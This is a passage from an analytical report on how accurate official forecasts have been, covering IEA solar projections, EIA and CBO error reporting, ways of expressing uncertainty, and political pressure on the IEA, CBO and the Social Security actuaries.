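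Modellers have good reason to include some limits on solar's growth, since a grid needs backup when the sun goes down. But such limits should take effect gradually as solar's share rises. They cannot explain why additions stopped growing in the first year of each projection, when solar supplied a tiny part of the world's electricity.

Policy and cost each affected the other, so the error cannot be divided neatly between them. Subsidies increased sales, sales lowered costs, and lower costs let governments set larger targets. In 2008, China's government set a solar target of 1.8 GW for 2020. By the end of 2016, it had raised that target to 105 GW. A model that holds policy fixed leaves out this feedback even if its experience curve is right.

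### Whether the IEA's scenarios are forecasts

The IEA usually defends its scenarios by saying that they are not forecasts. Its executive director, Fatih Birol, repeated this about the 2025 outlook, according to PV Tech's *Economic and demographic trends to create opportunities for solar*. As with budget baselines, an error in a conditional projection can be excused if its conditions were not met. The IEA can make this excuse with more justification than most agencies because it publishes several scenarios side by side.

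Corporate Knights' *Flawed forecasts* reports that investors and governments use the IEA's outlook to allocate capital and set energy policy, and that the IEA itself promotes it as "the gold standard of energy analysis". A government that expects little solar may build gas plants or delay work on its grid. If the projection is too low, the government bears the cost, whatever the IEA calls the outlook.

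Another, narrower weakness of the defence is that it covers the *World Energy Outlook* but not the IEA's annual renewables report, which does contain forecasts. In 2020 that report forecast that the world would add 1,092 GW of renewable capacity of all kinds from 2022 to 2026. *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision* (Gabbatiss, 2022) calculates that the 2022 edition raised this figure by 76 percent. The IEA attributed its latest increase to high fossil fuel prices and new policies after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which it could hardly have foreseen in 2020. But in 2025 alone the world added about 800 GW, nearly three-quarters of the original five-year forecast.

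### Whether the solar projections have improved

The IEA's recent short-range forecasts look more accurate. In October 2025 it expected solar additions of nearly 600 GW for that year, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). The outcome was 605 GW, but this is weak evidence because most of the year was already over. In its October report, the agency also lowered its forecast for all renewables from 2025 to 2030 by 5 percent, mainly because of policy changes in the United States and China, so it no longer revises in only one direction.

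The longer projections have caught up with current solar additions, but they still show little growth. In the two main scenarios of the 2025 outlook, annual solar additions average between 540 and 650 GW to 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. Additions in 2025 had already passed the lower figure. Touriño Jacobo (2026), in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*, reports that the newest renewables forecast puts global additions at 3,600 GW from 2026 to 2031. That averages 600 GW a year, almost exactly the level of 2025.

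A forecast of flat annual solar additions is easier to defend now than in 2018, because growth in additions slowed to around 12 percent in 2025 and solar now supplies over 8 percent of the world's electricity, enough for grid limits to matter in some countries. But if additions kept growing by 12 percent a year, the six-year total would be about 5,500 GW, and the IEA's forecast would be too low by a third. The IEA has not yet shown that it can project the trend correctly several years ahead, and the outcomes up to 2031 will be a fair test of whether it can.

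### EIA's new way of reporting its errors

EIA used to publish tables of average absolute percentage errors for its baseline, along with the share of projections that were too high. In its 2026 retrospective, EIA replaced these tables with charts, a data file and an online viewer. The file covers selected quantities in most of EIA's cases since 2005, including side cases, which the old tables left out.

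The change helps analysts. The old averages combined all horizons, so an error one year ahead counted the same as an error 15 years ahead, a flaw that O'Neill and Desai had pointed out in 2003. Some of the percentages were also meaningless. The average error for net petroleum imports was 487.5 percent, largely because actual imports fell close to zero and then became negative. With the data file, anyone can calculate errors at a fixed horizon, compare them with a naive benchmark or check whether a side case did better than the baseline. The charts also clearly show when successive vintages repeat the same mistake, which a single average hides.

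Other readers, such as journalists and legislators' assistants, could once look up in a minute that EIA's projections of coal power had missed by 49 percent on average and had almost always been too high. Now they must calculate that themselves or rely on phrases such as "more rapidly than projected". The new data also start in 2005, omitting a decade of vintages that the old tables covered, and the charts stop at 2030.

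The 2022 edition included another table showing how widely EIA's errors had scattered at each horizon from 0 to 15 years. This was arguably the most valuable part of the old format, because readers could have used it to put a range around a new projection. EIA could calculate all these figures from its own file and print them beside the charts, and it has given no good reason to make readers choose between the two.

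## How agencies express uncertainty

Agencies use five main devices to state the uncertainty of their projections.

The simplest way to express uncertainty is to attach a caveat to a single number. *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2018) gives an example from March 2017, when CBO estimated that a bill to repeal part of the Affordable Care Act would reduce deficits by $337 billion over ten years. CBO added that the responses of states, insurers, employers and others were hard to predict, but gave no range.

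High and low variants are extra projections above and below the main one. The UN's high variant assumes that women have half a child more on average than in its medium projection, and its low variant assumes half a child fewer. A side case changes assumptions to show the effect of one development, such as expensive oil. Agencies don't normally give probabilities for either variants or side cases.

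An agency can also build a prediction interval from its past errors. A fan chart shows several such intervals as shaded bands that widen with the forecast horizon. The Bank of England has published fan charts for inflation since 1996, according to VoxEU, and CBO included one for the budget surplus in its January 2001 outlook.

The fifth device is a fully probabilistic model, which gives each component of a projection its own range of possible paths and simulates them together. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2022* uses the median of several thousand simulated paths as its medium projection and publishes 80 and 95 percent intervals around it. Because each simulation produces a complete population, the UN can also estimate the probability of almost any population outcome, such as a decline in a country's population.

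| Device | What it tells the reader | Whether outcomes can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Single number with a caveat | The outcome may differ | No, because any outcome fits |
| High and low variants | The outcome could plausibly lie between them | Only loosely, without a stated probability |
| Side case | What follows if an assumption changes | Only if the changed assumption comes true |
| Interval from past errors | The outcome will fall inside with a stated probability, if errors stay the same size | Yes, with enough separate periods |
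| Probabilistic model | The probability of any outcome, if the model is right | Yes, with enough separate periods |

### Building an interval from past errors

Suppose an agency has made nine five-year projections, with errors of −8, −5, −3, −1, 0, 2, 4, 6 and 9 percent. If the next error comes from the same distribution and is independent of the others, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten. It falls outside the range of the first nine only if it is the lowest or the highest, which has a probability of 2 in 10, so that range is an 80 percent interval. For a new projection of 200, the interval for the outcome runs from 183 (200 / 1.09, an error of 9 percent) to 217 (200 / 0.92, an error of −8 percent).

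If an analyst instead drops the −8 and the 9, the interval from −5 to 6 contains seven of the nine past errors, or 78 percent, but the next error has only a 60 percent chance of falling within it. An interval fitted closely to a short record will usually be too narrow for future errors.

Many agencies get around the shortage of data by assuming a shape for the distribution. CBO's *Uncertainties in Projecting Budget Surpluses* (2001) explains how the agency did this for its fan chart. It had 19 errors for the current year and only 14 for five years ahead, after removing the effects of later laws. It assumed that errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation in the current year of 3.6 percent of federal revenue. Each further year adds an independent shock with a standard deviation of 5.1 percent. After *h* years:

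standard deviation = √(3.6² + h × 5.1²)

This gives a standard deviation of 6.2 percent of revenue one year ahead. In a normal distribution, 80 percent of outcomes lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre, so the 80 percent interval is plus or minus 8.0 percent of revenue. With revenue of about $2.2 trillion, that is roughly $180 billion either side of the projected surplus. CBO ran 8,000 simulations, which also allowed for interest on the debt, and published a similarly wide 80 percent range for 2002, from $125 billion to $497 billion.

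Five years ahead, the formula gives a standard deviation of 12.0 percent, but CBO's actual five-year errors had a root mean square of 16.5 percent. Its fan was therefore over a quarter narrower than one based on its past errors would have been. Those errors tended to grow from one year to the next. CBO assumed for simplicity that they carried over unchanged, and acknowledged that this made the stated uncertainty too low.

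CBO now often illustrates uncertainty with the two-thirds spread of its past errors, which in 2023 gave a band $0.9 trillion wide for total outlays in 2028. Such a band can also mislead when past errors are biased, because the spread measures how much errors differ from one another, not how far they are from zero. For benefit programmes and similar spending, CBO found that its eleventh-year projections were less accurate than its sixth-year ones, but their errors had a smaller spread (7.7 percent, against 8.4 percent) because nearly all the projections were too high. If past errors ranged from 8 to 14 percent, their full spread would be 6 percentage points, but a band of plus or minus 3 percent around each projection would have missed every outcome.

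### What the 2001 fan chart implied

By CBO's figures, the chance of a deficit was less than 5 percent in either 2002 or 2003 and 5 to 10 percent in each of the next three years, assuming no new laws. To examine what Congress could have known when it acted, Labonte (2005), in *Baseline Budget Projections*, used the same distribution but included the laws passed in 2001. With those laws, the chance of a deficit was about 5 percent in 2002 and 20 to 25 percent in 2006 (his text and table differ slightly). The government ran deficits in all five years.

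The fairest test leaves out the effects of new laws, because the fan did too. Demiroglu and Russek (2007), in *The Uncertainty of Budget Projections*, give the errors of the January 2001 projection on that basis, excluding interest. The table compares them with 80 percent limits calculated from the formula above:

| Fiscal year | 80 percent limit (plus or minus, percent of revenue) | Amount by which the projected surplus was too high (percent of revenue) |
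|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| 2002 | 8.0 | 17.9 |
| 2003 | 10.3 | 22.5 |
| 2004 | 12.2 | 16.6 |
| 2005 | 13.9 | 9.5 |
| 2006 | 15.3 | 3.8 |

Three of the six outcomes fall outside the interval. If the model were right, an error as large as the one for 2002 would occur about once in 250 tries. But the three misses are consecutive and largely share the same causes, the 2001 recession and an unexpected fall in tax revenue, so they amount to a single bad miss. The projection was also extreme to begin with.

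### Counting the outcomes inside

An analyst can test calibration by collecting many 80 percent intervals and counting how many contain the outcome. If 20 intervals are well calibrated and independent, the expected count is 16, and a count of 12 or fewer would occur only about 3 percent of the time. A count that low is therefore good evidence that the intervals are too narrow.

A test based on five independent intervals has little power to show whether an agency is well calibrated. If an agency's 80 percent intervals were well calibrated, three or fewer of the five would contain the outcome about 26 percent of the time. If its "80 percent" intervals contained only half of all outcomes, four or five would still contain the outcome about 19 percent of the time.

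Overlapping vintages can make a large sample behave like a very small one. Suppose an agency publishes twenty 80 percent intervals, ten for each of two independent periods, and the intervals within each period all succeed or all fail together. Even a perfectly calibrated agency would then have a 36 percent chance of scoring 10 or fewer out of 20, because missing in either period is enough. Similarly, a score of 20 out of 20 may reflect two quiet periods.

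Demiroglu and Russek checked 135 past errors against CBO's 90 percent range and found that only 5 percent fell outside. That suggests the range was, if anything, too wide. However, CBO had used the same errors to set the range's width, so the test was bound to be favourable. The errors also came from just 25 overlapping vintages.

In *Bayesian Probabilistic Population Projections for All Countries* (2012), Raftery and colleagues ran a better test, using the method that the UN later adopted. They fitted it only to data from 1950 to 1990, compared its projections for 1990 to 2010 with the actual outcomes, and found the intervals reasonably well calibrated. But the test covers one 20-year period, in which many countries experienced the same fall in fertility, and the researchers designed the method knowing what had happened in those years, so the result is little evidence about the calibration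 of intervals for 2100.

Nobody can check those intervals for decades, but revisions give some early information. In 2024 the UN put the chance that world population will peak this century at 80 percent, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier. A single revision of this size is weak evidence that the first estimate was wrong, because calibrated forecasters sometimes make revisions this large. Out of 100 events that a calibrated forecaster rates at 30 percent, 30 will happen. If the forecaster later raises some of them to 80 percent, four-fifths of those must happen, so the forecaster can raise up to 37 of the 100.

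### When variants move everything together

Agencies often build a high variant by setting every component high at once. This exaggerates the uncertainty in the total if the components vary independently. Suppose births, survival and migration each have an 80 percent interval of plus or minus 10 million people. Adding the three high values puts the high variant 30 million above the main projection. But independent errors partly cancel, so the 80 percent interval for the total is plus or minus √(10² + 10² + 10²), or about 17 million. A range of plus or minus 30 million would contain the outcome about 97 percent of the time.

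The same variants can make a ratio look far too certain. Suppose the main projection has 100 million workers and 30 million elderly people. The high variant, with more births, more migrants and longer lives, has 120 million and 36 million, and the low variant has 80 million and 24 million. All three give 30 elderly people per 100 workers, so a pension planner would see no uncertainty in the ratio. The main danger would be low birth rates combined with long lives, which neither variant includes.

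The UN's variants avoid this mistake because they change only fertility, but this means they cannot change the number of people over 80 in 2050. Raftery and colleagues found that the variants greatly understated uncertainty about the oldest age groups from about 2050. The variants also understated uncertainty in countries with high fertility and overstated it in many European countries, because they change fertility by half a child, which is a small change where women have six children and a large one where they have 1.5.

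It is reasonable to change several assumptions together when the changes have a common cause. CBO's pessimistic scenario of January 2001 combined slower growth, a lower tax share and higher health costs, on the theory that the boom of the late 1990s was temporary. Growth and tax revenue did then both fall short of expectations. But it is hard to know how unlikely such a combination is. On CBO's own fan chart, the scenario's surplus was at about the 30th percentile for 2002 and the 17th for 2006, so the scenario was mildly pessimistic for the first year and fairly pessimistic for the second. CBPP's *Surpluses or Deficits?* (2001) quoted CBO's comment that both its optimistic and pessimistic scenarios were "well within the range of uncertainty". But the pessimistic one still showed a surplus in every year to 2011, so a legislator who took it as the worst case would have ruled out deficits.

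### New kinds of change

An interval built from past errors assumes that future surprises will be about as large as past ones. CBO warned in January 2001 that its record contained only one full recession and no year with inflation above 7 percent. Demiroglu and Russek had a longer record in 2007, but it was still unusually calm, with three recessions in 26 years compared with seven in the previous 31. Allowing for the volatility of the whole period since the Second World War would have widened their fan by 14 to 38 percent, depending on the year. They kept the narrower fan and noted that analysts generally did not expect high volatility to return within five years.

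A financial crisis began later that year. In the 2007 fan chart, the chance of a 2009 deficit above $613 billion was only 5 percent. Widening the fan by 38 percent would have raised that limit to about $800 billion, but the actual deficit was $1.4 trillion. New laws were responsible for part of the deficit. But in January 2009, before the stimulus law passed, CBO already expected a deficit of about $1.2 trillion, and the bank rescue made up only about $180 billion of that.

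The 2025 tariffs are a clearer example, because past errors in projections of customs duties gave no indication of a change that large. Now that CBO has added the change to its record of errors, intervals based on that record will be wider, but only for projections made after the tariffs.

A probabilistic model has the same weakness. The UN estimates its fertility model from data since 1950, and world fertility has been above the replacement level throughout that period. The data include individual countries that fell below it, but they provide little evidence on whether fertility eventually recovers when most of the world is below replacement.

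Side cases can include developments that have never happened, although even EIA's high-supply case proved too low for gas in some years. Anyone using long-range projections needs both an interval for ordinary errors and a few side cases that deliberately go beyond the historical record.

### Incredible certitude

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, uses the phrase "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on assumptions too weak to support them. His main example is how CBO scores bills, or estimates their effect on the budget. In March 2010, CBO's director wrote to the Speaker of the House that the Affordable Care Act and a companion bill would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years, but included no measure of uncertainty. The economist Alan Auerbach had written in 1996 that for many tax changes one could honestly report half or twice the official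 estimate. By that standard, the saving could have been anywhere from $69 billion to $276 billion.

Manski calls such a score a "conventional certitude", a figure that both parties and the press accept as true although it may not be. He proposes that CBO publish a low and a high score for each bill. In the VoxEU column, he describes the two scores as the result of varying the assumptions. In 2018 he suggested using the 10th and 90th percentiles of possible outcomes, a stronger proposal because it attaches probabilities to the scores.

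Manski's criticism also applies to figures about the present. In *Communicating Uncertainty in Official Economic Statistics*, Manski (2014) distinguishes uncertainty that later data will reduce, as with early estimates of GDP, from uncertainty that persists, as when households don't answer a survey. A third kind comes from uncertainty about the concept being measured, such as how to adjust employment for seasonal changes. A projection interval calculated as if the starting point were known leaves out all three.

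The usual reply is that legislators need one number. President Lyndon Johnson supposedly told an economist who offered him a likely range, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former CBO director, told Manski that Congress would be highly displeased with interval scores. In PBS (2009), the budget scholar Allen Schick said Washington "has no stomach for ranges", though he added that the exact number is always wrong.

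Congress uses cost estimates from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) to enforce its budget rules. As the National Taxpayers Union explains, enforcement requires a specific amount for each year. CBO takes that amount from the middle of the distribution of likely outcomes.

Manski answers most of the arguments for publishing a single number. He argues that there is little support for the claim that people cannot cope with uncertainty. Severe intolerance of it is a feature of generalised anxiety disorder, which affects at most about 7 percent of people during their lives. People who treat an estimate as certain also have no reason to gather more information or spread their risks, which weakens the argument that a single number simplifies decisions. If Congress were sure of saving $138 billion, for example, it would not set money aside in case the saving failed to appear. British politicians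 also seem able to work with ranges, since the government requires upper and lower bounds for costs and benefits in the impact assessments that accompany its bills.

Budget enforcement requires one official number, but CBO could still print a range beside it, as Manski proposes. A more serious difficulty is that the true cost of most laws remains unknown, so CBO could publish ranges that were far too narrow for years without anyone noticing. Ranges that included zero would still be useful, because they would show members of Congress that CBO could not say with confidence whether a bill would raise or lower the deficit.

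### Whether stating uncertainty reduces trust

Manski fears that the public will one day stop believing official figures altogether. In the National Academies' *Communicating Uncertainty*, he argues that agencies may need to state uncertainty to keep the public's trust. Officials often fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce trust, and researchers have tested this with the public.

*The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read a figure on a subject such as unemployment, migration or global warming, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal statement that it could be higher or lower. People who saw a range recognised that the figure was uncertain, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly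 or not at all. The verbal statements reduced trust more, which is a problem for agencies that publish a single number with a verbal caveat.

Those experiments concerned facts about the present. *Acknowledging Uncertainty Impacts Public Acceptance of Climate Scientists' Predictions* (Howe et al., 2019) tested predictions of sea-level rise on a national sample of Americans. Trust in the scientists increased when the prediction came with both a best and a worst case, but not when it came with only the worst case. The gain disappeared when the text added that nobody could quantify the full effects because storm surges are unpredictable. An agency may therefore lose the trust it gains by publishing an interval if it also warns that the interval omits new kinds of change.

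In Joslyn and LeClerc's *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012), participants played the manager of a road maintenance company. Each night they decided whether to pay to salt the roads or risk a penalty if the roads froze. Participants who saw the probability of freezing as well as the forecast temperature made better decisions and trusted the forecasts more. When the forecasts became less accurate, participants who saw only the temperature grew reluctant to act on them, and adding the probability reduced this effect.

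That last result is the most relevant to agencies with long records of error, although the participants saw many outcomes within an hour, while users of a ten-year projection see very few. These studies suggest that fear of losing public trust is a poor reason to withhold a numerical range, but none of them tested legislators, who may prefer a single number for reasons unrelated to trust.

### Probabilities for scenarios

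The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions in 2000. It gave none of them a probability and described them all as equally sound. In 2001 the panel used them to project that the world would warm by 1.4 to 5.8 °C between 1990 and 2100, again without saying which part of the range was more likely.

Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, objected in *What Is 'Dangerous' Climate Change?* (2001) to experts' refusal to say how likely each scenario is. A government deciding how much to spend on cutting emissions needs to know whether warming of 5.8 °C is a remote possibility or a likely one. Schneider argued that if the experts don't say, users will supply their own probabilities, even though most of them know less than the experts. Many would treat every scenario as equally likely.

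The probabilities that assumption produces depend on whether it is applied to scenarios or to families of scenarios. The panel highlighted six scenarios from four families, and three of the six belonged to a single family with rapid economic growth. That family gets a probability of one half if the six scenarios are weighted equally, but one quarter if the four families are. The most fossil-fuel-intensive scenario, which is one of those three, gets one-sixth with equal weights for scenarios and one-twelfth with equal weights for families.

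Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who helped write the scenarios, replied in *Identifying Dangers in an Uncertain Climate* (2001). They argued that scientists can estimate probabilities for physical systems from repeated observations, but that no such record exists for a century of social and technological change. Emissions also depend on choices people have yet to make, partly in response to the scenarios themselves. Grübler and Nakićenović feared that probabilities would replace an admission of ignorance with expert opinion that only looked precise.

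The dispute is partly about what a probability is. Schneider meant a degree of belief, which experts can hold and revise without any record of frequencies. Grübler and Nakićenović were right that nobody could test such beliefs for emissions in 2100, and the poor record of long-range energy projections supports their doubts about expert judgement. But people still need probabilities when a report leaves them out. For example, an engineer who chooses the height of a sea wall has implicitly decided that some amounts of warming are too unlikely to build for.

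Their point about choices is stronger, but it applies only to some of the uncertainty. A government should not treat its own future policy as a random event, but it can assign probabilities to things it doesn't control, such as how strongly the climate responds to emissions or how fast the cost of solar panels falls. The most defensible approach is to write a separate scenario for each policy and give a probability distribution within each one. CBO's fan chart already worked this way, since its probabilities applied only if the law stayed the same. The question of which uncertainties should get probabilities also applies to the AI scenarios published by the British government and the OECD.

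## Political pressure on projections

Most of the errors described so far came from assumptions that an analyst with no stake in the result could have made. But politicians often do have a stake, and they can influence a projection or its use in four ways. A government can publish forecasts that make its plans look better. Legislators can choose a baseline or assumptions that give the result they want. Politicians can threaten forecasters' jobs or funding. They can also quote only the projections that suit them.

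### Optimistic forecasts by governments

Anyone who benefits from a forecast has a motive to shade it, including AI companies that forecast their own progress. The best evidence that governments do so comes from Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, who compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries. Twenty-six are European, largely because the European Union's budget rules lead governments there to report their forecasts. The others are the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Chile, Mexico and South Africa. On average, the forecasts were too optimistic at every horizon:

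| Horizon | Budget balance too favourable by (percent of GDP) | Economic growth too high by (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Two years | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Three years | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Frankel also estimated that when growth falls one percentage point short of the forecast, the budget balance worsens by about half a percent of GDP. By that estimate, optimism about growth explains nearly all of the budget bias one year ahead, but three years ahead it explains only about 0.9 percent of GDP out of the 1.5 percent bias. Some of the rest may come from governments spending more than they planned. American and British forecasts three years ahead were too favourable by around 3 percent of GDP, about the size of the two countries' average deficits, so in effect both governments kept forecasting that their deficits would disappear.

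Budget rules made the bias worse, because changing a forecast is much easier than raising taxes or cutting spending. The EU's Stability and Growth Pact limits deficits to 3 percent of GDP, and Frankel found that the euro countries bound by it made more optimistic forecasts than other countries, especially during booms. According to a follow-up, *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, until the debt crisis of 2010 most euro governments with deficits above the limit predicted every year that their deficits would soon fall below it.

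The averages alone don't prove a political motive. Most of the data come from 1999 to 2011, and the financial crisis hit nearly all 33 countries at once, so a three-year forecast made in 2006 would look optimistic whoever made it. Frankel's most prominent example is the White House's 2001 projection of nearly $5 trillion in surpluses over ten years, but CBO, which had nothing to gain, projected $5.6 trillion that January.

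Differences between countries are better evidence, because the crisis affected countries inside and outside the euro. Canada, New Zealand and South Africa were too pessimistic about their budgets on average. Frankel also cites a 2006 study by Brück and Stephan, which concluded that euro governments had manipulated their deficit forecasts before elections, a pattern that a recession cannot easily explain.

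Econbrowser's *CBO, CEA-OMB-Treasury, and SPF GDP Forecasts* (2025) shows that the White House's recent GDP forecast is far above both CBO's projection and the median of the Survey of Professional Forecasters in the later years. Different policy assumptions explain less of this gap than usual, because Congress had already passed the President's main tax bill and CBO had included it in its projection, along with higher tariffs and lower immigration. CBO raised its growth projection for 2026 by 0.4 percentage points, mainly because of the bill. The administration's higher GDP path also inflates its projected tax revenue.

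### The baseline for the 2025 tax bill

Legislators can change the measured cost of a bill without altering any forecast. Most of the personal tax cuts Congress passed in 2017 were due to expire at the end of 2025, so CBO's current-law baseline included the resulting extra revenue. Senate Republicans instead measured their 2025 tax bill against a "current policy" baseline, which assumed the tax cuts would continue, so extending them appeared to cost nothing.

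In June 2025 CBO estimated that the Senate's bill would increase deficits by about $3.3 trillion over ten years compared with current law, but reduce them by about $0.5 trillion compared with the Senate's baseline. The choice of baseline does not affect how much the government would borrow under the bill.

The Senate chose this baseline so that it could make the 2017 tax cuts permanent. Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority but does not allow the bill to increase deficits beyond the years the budget covers. That restriction is largely why the tax cuts had an expiry date, but a permanent extension that counted as free would not violate it. Lindsey Graham, the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, set the baseline, and Republicans upheld it in a party-line vote.

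Supporters of the Senate's current-policy baseline had a reasonable argument. CBO assumes in its baseline that most expiring benefit programmes will continue but most expiring tax breaks will end, so extending a tax cut looks more expensive than extending a programme. The Senate's baseline was probably also the better prediction of revenue, since few people expected Congress to let all the tax cuts lapse.

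Congress switched baselines partway through, which left part of the cost unrecorded. Suppose it cuts taxes by $100 billion a year for five years, then extends the cut for another five. Measured against current law, each bill costs $500 billion. If Congress measures the first bill against current law and the second against current policy, the second is recorded as costing nothing. The recorded total is then $500 billion, although the government has given up $1 trillion. Congress did much the same with the 2017 tax cuts, counting them as temporary when it passed them and as permanent when it extended them. The 2025 bill also created tax breaks for tips and overtime pay that end after 2028, and the Senate counted their cost only until then, so a future Congress could do the same again.

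A consistent current-policy rule would be defensible, but this was not one. CBO limited the damage by publishing both estimates.

### The return of the IEA's Current Policies Scenario

The IEA has faced similar disputes over its scenarios, with pressure from both sides. Its Current Policies Scenario includes only measures already in law, while its Stated Policies Scenario adds plans the agency thinks governments are likely to carry out. The IEA dropped the Current Policies Scenario in 2020. It has since attributed that decision to the upheaval of the pandemic, but The Irish Times' *Oil and gas demand to rise for 25 years without global change* (2025) reports that campaigners had complained that the scenario understated the growth of renewable energy.

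By 2024 even the IEA's most cautious scenario showed demand for coal, oil and gas peaking before 2030. That March, two senior Republicans in Congress wrote in a letter that the agency's modelling was no longer balanced, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *International Energy Agency has Abandoned its Energy Security Mission* (2024). Fatih Birol, the IEA's executive director, replied that the old scenario "was not a policy-neutral approach" because it ignored policies that governments had announced, according to Axios' *IEA defends energy outlooks in letter to GOP* (2024). In December, *Barrasso Issues Report on the International Energy Agency* (2024) publicised a Republican senator's demand for a "business as usual" case like the EIA's.

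The pressure grew after Donald Trump returned to office. *Trump team pushes for ouster of top IEA official* (Dabbs and Schonhardt, 2025) describes several forms of it, relying partly on anonymous sources. Energy Department officials tried to replace the IEA's second-in-command, Mary Warlick. American officials urged the agency in meetings to stop publishing data that they thought favoured clean energy. Members of the House threatened to withdraw the agency's American funding. In July 2025 Chris Wright, the energy secretary, said publicly that the United States would either reform the IEA or leave. The United States provides 14 percent of the IEA's budget according to the agency, but about a quarter according to *US Threatens to Leave IEA Unless Agency Reforms on Climate Issues* (2026), a Reuters report in Offshore Engineer.

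The Current Policies Scenario returned in November 2025. The IEA denied bringing it back because of American pressure and said its member governments had wanted several scenarios. AFP's *IEA feels the heat as Washington pushes pro-oil agenda* (2025) quotes an anonymous source close to the agency's discussions who called the scenario's return "an attempt to placate the US a little". The House Energy and Commerce Committee (2025) welcomed the change, which its leaders had been requesting, in a letter to Birol days before publication.

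The threats and their timing are well documented, but the only direct evidence that they caused the change comes from that one anonymous source. The IEA officially says it revisited the scenario because the pandemic and the energy crisis had passed. That does not explain why Birol was still defending the scenario's removal in April 2024. American pressure probably contributed, although nobody outside the agency can say how much.

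In the restored scenario, oil demand rises from 100 million barrels a day in 2024 to 113 million in 2050, whereas under stated policies it peaks at 102 million by 2030. Evans and Nam (2025), in *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030*, report that the restored scenario implies warming of 2.9 °C by 2100, compared with 2.5 °C under stated policies.

Publishing a current-law case beside other scenarios is sound practice, and both CBO and EIA use one. But the name of this scenario is misleading. IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) explains that it also assumes slow progress on obstacles such as weak grids and a shortage of finance, so new technologies tend to spread more slowly than in recent years. The gap between the two scenarios therefore reflects these assumptions as well as policy. The IEA has long underestimated solar power, so readers have good reason to doubt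 an assumption that adoption will slow.

Restoring the scenario did not satisfy the US government. In February 2026 Wright threatened to leave the agency unless it dropped its net-zero work within a year, AFP reported in *US threatens to leave IEA if net zero focus remains* (2026). He repeated the threat in September. The IEA has not complied so far. Its November 2026 outlook kept the net-zero scenario alongside the other two, according to *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history'* (Evans, 2026).

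### The attempt to remove CBO's director

CBO's director is easier to threaten than the head of an international agency. Either chamber of Congress can remove the director with a resolution, according to The Lobby News' *Removing the Director of the Congressional Budget Office* (2026). On 15 January 2026 Cory Mills, a House Republican, introduced a resolution to remove the director, Phillip Swagel, with immediate effect, and it has no preamble giving reasons.

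The House referred the resolution to its Budget Committee the same day, and in June the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026) still listed the referral as the last action. Another bill from the day of the referral, indexed in the Congressional Record on GovInfo as "China Budget Office: redesignate", apparently proposed renaming CBO. Both look more like protests than serious attempts to change the agency.

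Bruce Thompson, a former Treasury official, argued in a February 2026 opinion article that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) repeatedly underestimates revenue, and that this encourages tax increases and discourages tax cuts. He pointed out that CBO underestimated revenue in 2025 by about $330 billion and underestimated corporate taxes in five of the last six years.

CBO's recent errors don't support the claim that it has a lasting bias. More than a third of the 2025 error came from tariffs that CBO was not supposed to predict. Thompson cites CBO's average revenue error of 6 percent since 1983, but that figure doesn't show whether the projections were too high or too low. On average they have been slightly too high, which would make tax cuts look more affordable. He also writes that CBO ignores the benefits of lower tax rates for investment and growth, but CBO raised its growth projection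 because of the 2025 tax law.

CBO's main defence against such criticism is openness. *Transparency at CBO* (2026), its annual report on the subject, lists 51 data files the agency released in 2025, along with computer code and reviews of its own accuracy. Swagel met more than a hundred members of Congress that year, many of them to discuss the tax bill. CBO plans to publish more of its models in 2026. Openness helps outsiders find errors and makes it harder for the agency to quietly adjust an estimate to please a powerful member.

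A resolution that never reaches a vote could still influence CBO, because the director knows that a House majority could act at any time. There is no evidence that it has. If it had, CBO's projections would probably have moved towards the administration's and away from private forecasters' after January 2026, without new data to justify the change.

### Selective use of honest projections

When several honest projections exist, politicians can choose among them without influencing the forecasters. In early 2024 the Biden administration paused approvals of new liquefied natural gas exports. David Turk, the deputy energy secretary and a former deputy head of the IEA, defended the pause in the Senate by citing IEA findings that global gas demand would decline. The House Energy and Commerce Committee later accused the administration of using the IEA's figures while ignoring the EIA's.

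Turk quoted the IEA accurately, but the IEA's scenarios are not forecasts, and their results depend heavily on the policies they assume. In the 2025 outlook, gas demand rises by 31 percent by 2050 under current policies, but under stated policies it grows until 2035 and then levels off. In the 2024 outlook, the stated-policies scenario had gas peaking by 2030. A minister who relied only on that edition would have presented the 2030 date as settled, although the IEA moved it back by about five years in the next edition.

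The administration's opponents have been selective too. Evans and Nam note that American critics describe "business as usual" as the likely future and call the stated-policies scenario unrealistic. The IEA says that its Current Policies Scenario is not business as usual, and it assigns no probabilities to its scenarios. When a witness quotes a single figure, a legislator can guard against selective use by either side by asking for the whole set of scenarios and at least one other agency's projection.

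### When forecasters resist pressure too well

Forecasters who resist political pressure can also make biased projections. Konstantin Kashin, Gary King and Samir Soneji argued in two 2015 papers that this happened at the US Social Security Administration (SSA), whose actuaries project Social Security's finances. *Systematic Bias and Nontransparency in US Social Security Administration Forecasts* compared the agency's demographic and financial forecasts since the 1980s with what happened. The forecasts showed little bias until about 2000. After that, the errors grew, and most made Social Security's trust funds look healthier than they turned out to be. The agency's high and low variants also became a less reliable guide to how far outcomes might differ from the forecasts.

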